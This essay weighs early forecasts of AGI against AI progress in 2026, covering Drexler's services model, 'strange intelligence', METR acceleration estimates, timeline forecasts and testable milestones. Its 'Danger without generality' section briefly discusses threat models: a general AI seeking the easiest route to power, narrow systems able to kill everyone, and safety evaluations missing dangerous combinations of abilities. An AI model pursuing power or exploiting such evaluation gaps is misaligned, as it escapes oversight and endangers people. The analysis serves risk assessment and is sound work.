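Long before anyone claimed to have built AGI, people made conflicting predictions about whether one machine would do everything or many would divide the work, and whether a single project would get far ahead of the rest. AI is now advanced enough to show which predictions were closest.

### Old forecasts against the AI of 2026

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a single machine that could optimise in any domain. In Bostrom's 2014 version, one project's machine first matches an ordinary person. It then reaches a point he called the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. Finally it matches humanity combined. Bostrom thought this would more likely take days, months or years than decades, and that one project would probably end up in charge unless the competitors had already agreed to cooperate.

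They were right that one system could cover a huge range of work, and Yudkowsky was right that fairly simple methods could produce it. But no machine has matched an ordinary person in the way Bostrom's first stage requires. The leading models became better than nearly everyone at mathematics while still making mistakes about coffee mugs that few people would make. One project has not left the others behind either, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have models that solve famous problems. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted the predicted sudden climb, because it starts from a stage that AI has arguably not reached.

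Hanson expected programmers to keep slowly adding modules to their libraries. In his 2014 reply to Bostrom on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Twelve years later, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. He also thought people were bad at writing software that writes software, a reasonable observation about the past that predicted later progress poorly.

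Hanson's predictions about the economics were better. He expected teams that found an improvement to sell access to it and spend the money on the next one, and he thought cheaper hardware drove most progress in software. AI companies do sell access to their models, and they train them on enormous numbers of chips. However, they sell the use of a finished model and keep much of the method secret, so improvements spread less widely than Hanson expected.

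Drexler offered a third picture in January 2019. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can expand until it covers nearly everything. Drexler told a workshop that month that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI (*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, 2019).

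Drexler also expected AI to speed up its own development, but without any machine rewriting itself. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research too, with fixed systems building other fixed systems. His favourite example of a service was translation. A superb translator might need to know psychology, history and engineering, but it would not need broad aims to match, because its job would only be to turn one piece of text into another.

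Much of Drexler's forecast has held up. Companies use AI to develop AI, and a released model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But Drexler thought that combining focused abilities would be the best way to build broad ones, and that developers would have little reason to build general agents. OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2 the following month. Each of its successors provides many services with a single set of parameters, and companies compete to turn these models into agents. Drexler later acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services.

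His model is also hard to refute because it describes what AI systems do and leaves open how developers build them. One language model with three uses can count as three services. This makes his model a sensible way to think about regulation or safety testing, where the use matters most, but weaker as a forecast.

### The straight line and "strange intelligence"

Bostrom's stages put machines and people on one scale, with narrow AI below us, AGI level with us and superintelligence above. In 2005, Kurzweil similarly expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow until it resembled human intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists.

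They argue partly that "human-level" is a poor benchmark because it is vague, people keep redefining it, and it favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Their deeper objection is the familiar problem of weights: there is no correct way to add up success at different kinds of goals. Even the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially assumes that intelligence can be measured as a number.

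The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system a "savant" if it far exceeds people at some things and falls well below them at others, and she put language models in this category. She warned that anyone who waits for AI to behave like a normal person before expecting superintelligence may be caught off guard, because developers would have to make the models worse at some things to get that behavior.

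Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of mind a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of abilities and errors is unlike ours. The opposite is a "familiar" intelligence, and both come in degrees. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either.

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet a program that labels photographs will call it something absurd. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence. An absurd mistake reveals a blind spot, and finding out how big it is takes more testing.

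The argument about scales is persuasive, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different human skills correlate poorly. But people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and this pattern, called the positive manifold, is among the most firmly established findings in psychology. Benchmark scores for AI models correlate strongly too. A single number therefore loses less information when we compare two language models than when we compare a language model with a person.

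They also expect people to go on outperforming machines at something for as long as the two have different designs, but that doesn't follow. If people score 100 on each of three skills and a machine scores 900, 300 and 110, the machine is very uneven and its intelligence may be very strange, but it is better than people at all three.

Uneven capabilities change what the arrival of human-level AI would look like. If machines passed people at mathematics in 2025, programming in 2027, running a company in 2031 and nursing in 2036, they would have been superhuman at mathematics for eleven years by the time they were at least human-level at all four. If "AGI" means matching people at everything, the first AGI will already be far above people at most things.

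### Why some abilities lag behind

Whether AI systems stay uneven depends on why they are uneven now. One cause is that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research topic.

On 20 November METR published an update on its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To judge how bad the result on evaluations is, we would need to know how often the same staff would find a human researcher's design useful. Still, both results fit the idea that judgement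 is improving more slowly than skill at checkable work.

Slow feedback is another cause. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, estimates that a model learns roughly one bit from each task it attempts: whether it succeeded. In thirty days of continuous practice, a model gets 43,200 results from one-minute tasks but only one from a month-long project. One bit is an overestimate for hard projects, because a result carries a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets an average of about 0.08 bits per attempt.

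Developers can reduce this problem by running many copies and grading parts of a project separately. If all the work happens on a computer, an agent may also need only an hour for what takes a person a month. But all of this helps much less with a business strategy or a cancer treatment, where nobody knows for years whether it worked.

Large projects don't divide neatly into small ones. A programmer who finishes one part of a big system often learns something about the rest, perhaps that the original plan won't work. If a separate agent writes each part and then loses its memory, that knowledge disappears.

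Data is scarce for skills that people rarely write down and for work that companies keep private. This scarcity matters more when a system needs a lot of data to learn. The same essay points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. A reader replied that the teenager has had about fifteen years of preparation. That is a good reply, and it suggests why a broadly trained model might eventually learn new jobs quickly. Physical work combines most of these difficulties.

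### What could even them out

Developers can fill some gaps in a model's abilities by training it on more kinds of work. A bolder plan is to let copies of a model each learn a different job, then combine what they have learned. *Second Thoughts* doubts that this would work, because the parameters of a copy working as an accountant and one working as a therapist would have changed in different directions, and the accountant copy would also have learned clients' secrets. Training one model on records from all the jobs would avoid merging parameters but would not solve the problem of secrets.

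Tools can make up for a model's weak skills without further training. A model that is bad at multiplication can write a short program to multiply, and one that plays chess badly can consult a chess engine. This resembles Drexler's services, with a language model choosing which service to use. The approach works only where someone has built a suitable tool, and nobody has a program that reliably recognises a good research idea.

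AI systems working as researchers could also improve AI's weak areas by writing practice tasks, building simulations and designing checkers for fields that human developers have neglected. If these systems became good and plentiful enough, much of today's unevenness might turn out to reflect a shortage of human researchers' time.

### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who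 expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

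Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They then estimate when the AI researcher will arrive in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
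| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run their own model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these methods rely heavily on recent data about one company. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In August, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They were right to change their minds, but a model that has just failed so badly is a poor basis for a precise date.

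Nor does a fast approach to automated research guarantee an explosion afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two by breaking the process into a loop:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort.
3. More effort produces better models.

The second step could fail if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no such bottleneck. Davidson agrees that the present speed-up rules out the most extreme bottlenecks, but thinks a bottleneck could still appear later. The 1.7 figure also suggests that research has not reached Bostrom's crossover. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.7, removing it would cut the pace by 41%, so people still account for more than half of it.

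METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and it is good evidence that AI will soon be much better at them. It is weaker evidence that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, because that also requires rapid progress in areas where feedback is slow and success is hard to define.

### The weakest step

Most valuable work is a series of steps that all have to go right. Take an invented research project in which an AI agent does everything:

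| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Run the experiment | 0.98 |
| Write the code | 0.95 |
| Analyse the results | 0.95 |
| Design the experiment | 0.90 |
| Choose a question worth answering | 0.25 |

If the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 20%. Here is what different improvements would do:

| Improvement | Chance that the project succeeds |
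|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Make the best step perfect | 20.3% |
| Make the four best steps perfect | 25% |
| Raise the worst step to 0.5 | 40% |
| Raise the worst step to 0.95 | 76% |

A benchmark that averaged the five steps would give this agent 81%, which makes it sound nearly ready to work alone. Raising the worst step to 0.95 would lift the average only to 95%, but it would nearly quadruple the number of successful projects.

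An agent can make up for a weak step by checking its work and trying again. If it could recognise a bad question, it would have a 58% chance of finding a good one within three attempts, and the project would have a 46% chance of success. Without a reliable check, it cannot tell which attempt to keep.

The same arithmetic predicts sudden jumps. Suppose that three of a project's five steps each succeed 25% of the time and the other two each succeed 95% of the time. The whole project then succeeds only 1.4% of the time. If developers raise the weak steps to 95% one at a time, the project's success rate rises to 5%, then 20%, then 77%. Each improvement is the same size, but the last one turns an unreliable agent into a useful one. Someone who tracked only whether whole projects succeeded would see little progress and then a sudden jump.

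Speed can also jump. Suppose an agent does four steps of a project in an hour each and a person takes 36 hours to do the fifth, so the project takes 40 hours. Once the agent can do the fifth step in an hour, the project takes five hours. *Second Thoughts* compares this sort of change to a phase change in physics. The person in charge would come in every morning to find that the AI team had done two weeks' work overnight, and would soon struggle just to follow it.

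Such jumps are not inevitable. Fixing one weak step may only expose a later one that nobody had noticed because projects had always failed before reaching it. Testing each step separately would give some warning of either outcome.

### Danger without generality

Armstrong suggested in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. He also saw a reason to worry more about general systems, which can search for the easiest of many ways to gain power, while a narrow system has only one way and it has to work. A participant in the discussion answered that a narrow system might already be powerful enough to kill everyone, in which case extra power would hardly matter.

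Another participant pointed out that a person can supply the general ability a narrow tool lacks. In the invented project, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on its own, but 76% of the time when paired with a person who chooses good questions 95% of the time. If the project were an attack on a power grid, an evaluation of the agent alone would badly understate the danger. Evaluators should therefore also test dangerous abilities with a skilled person supplying whatever the system lacks.

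Someone in the same discussion proposed a narrow AI that would protect us by stopping competing AIs and doing nothing else. Someone replied that it was hard to imagine such a system that wouldn't also be a weapon against any country's computers, and that governments and terrorists would want it. Whether people could keep it under control would then matter more than how general it was.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that serious risk does not require broad superiority. The danger also depends on how freely a system acts, what resources it can use, which decisions people have handed to it and how many institutions rely on it. A mediocre model that a thousand hospitals use could make the same mistake in all of them at once. They add that this does not establish a route to human extinction, which would need a separate explanation of why every safeguard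 failed and people could not recover.

They also describe how safety evaluations can fail. Testers may leave out an ability that matters, or test the parts of a system separately when the danger comes from the combination. A model with a safe record in programming may still give dangerous medical advice, and a model that is harmless in a chat window may not be harmless with access to a bank's software. A company may also consider a model safe because it cannot do one step of a dangerous project, but the model may no longer be safe once it improves at that step.

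### Turning "AGI by 2028" into something testable

Forecasters often give a precise date for a vaguely defined event. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase more exactly before anyone could check the prediction. The post estimated the chance of it coming true under that definition at about 6%. It also said it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps, so that people could check its progress before the deadline.

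Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast that was much easier to check. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours of work. This was her middle estimate, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model in January managed about five hours. By early March a new one had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low. She could see this ten months before the end of the forecast period because she had given numbers.

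Her example also shows that the test used to check a forecast can become too imprecise as AI improves. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, so the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster has to choose a measure that will still work if AI improves faster than expected.

The AI Futures Project has made detailed predictions and estimated when milestones will be reached. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities predicted in the group's best-known scenario were changing at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "Automated Coder" to mid-2028, from the late 2029 he had estimated three months earlier.

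One proposed milestone for advanced AI is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition avoids the word "intelligence" and captures what many people care about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they had tried to predict the milestone from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be enough. No company will actually face the choice, so people could also argue for years about whether the milestone had passed.

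A forecast about a named task avoids most of these problems. Here is an invented one:

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Prepare the yearly accounts of a company with 50 employees from its raw records |
| Help allowed | Any software, but no human input after the start |
| Reliability | Auditors accept at least 95 out of 100 sets of accounts without correction |
| Cost | Less than $500 a set |
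| Date | By 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 70% |

Anyone can score this forecast afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster in the example gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if AI can do the accounts in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it can't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster with real knowledge should do better on average.

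A forecaster could write ten such claims, covering work as different as accounts, nursing, negotiation and plumbing, and use "AGI" to mean a system that can do all ten. Suppose each claim has an 80% chance of coming true by 2035. If the ten are independent, the chance of AGI by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one underlying ability decides them all, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%. Two people can therefore agree about every task and still give very different odds for AGI, because they disagree about how closely the abilities are linked. The results would also be evidence about that link. If AI systems became able to do all ten tasks within a few months, without separate training for each, that would favour a single ability, while a spread of twenty years would count heavily against one.
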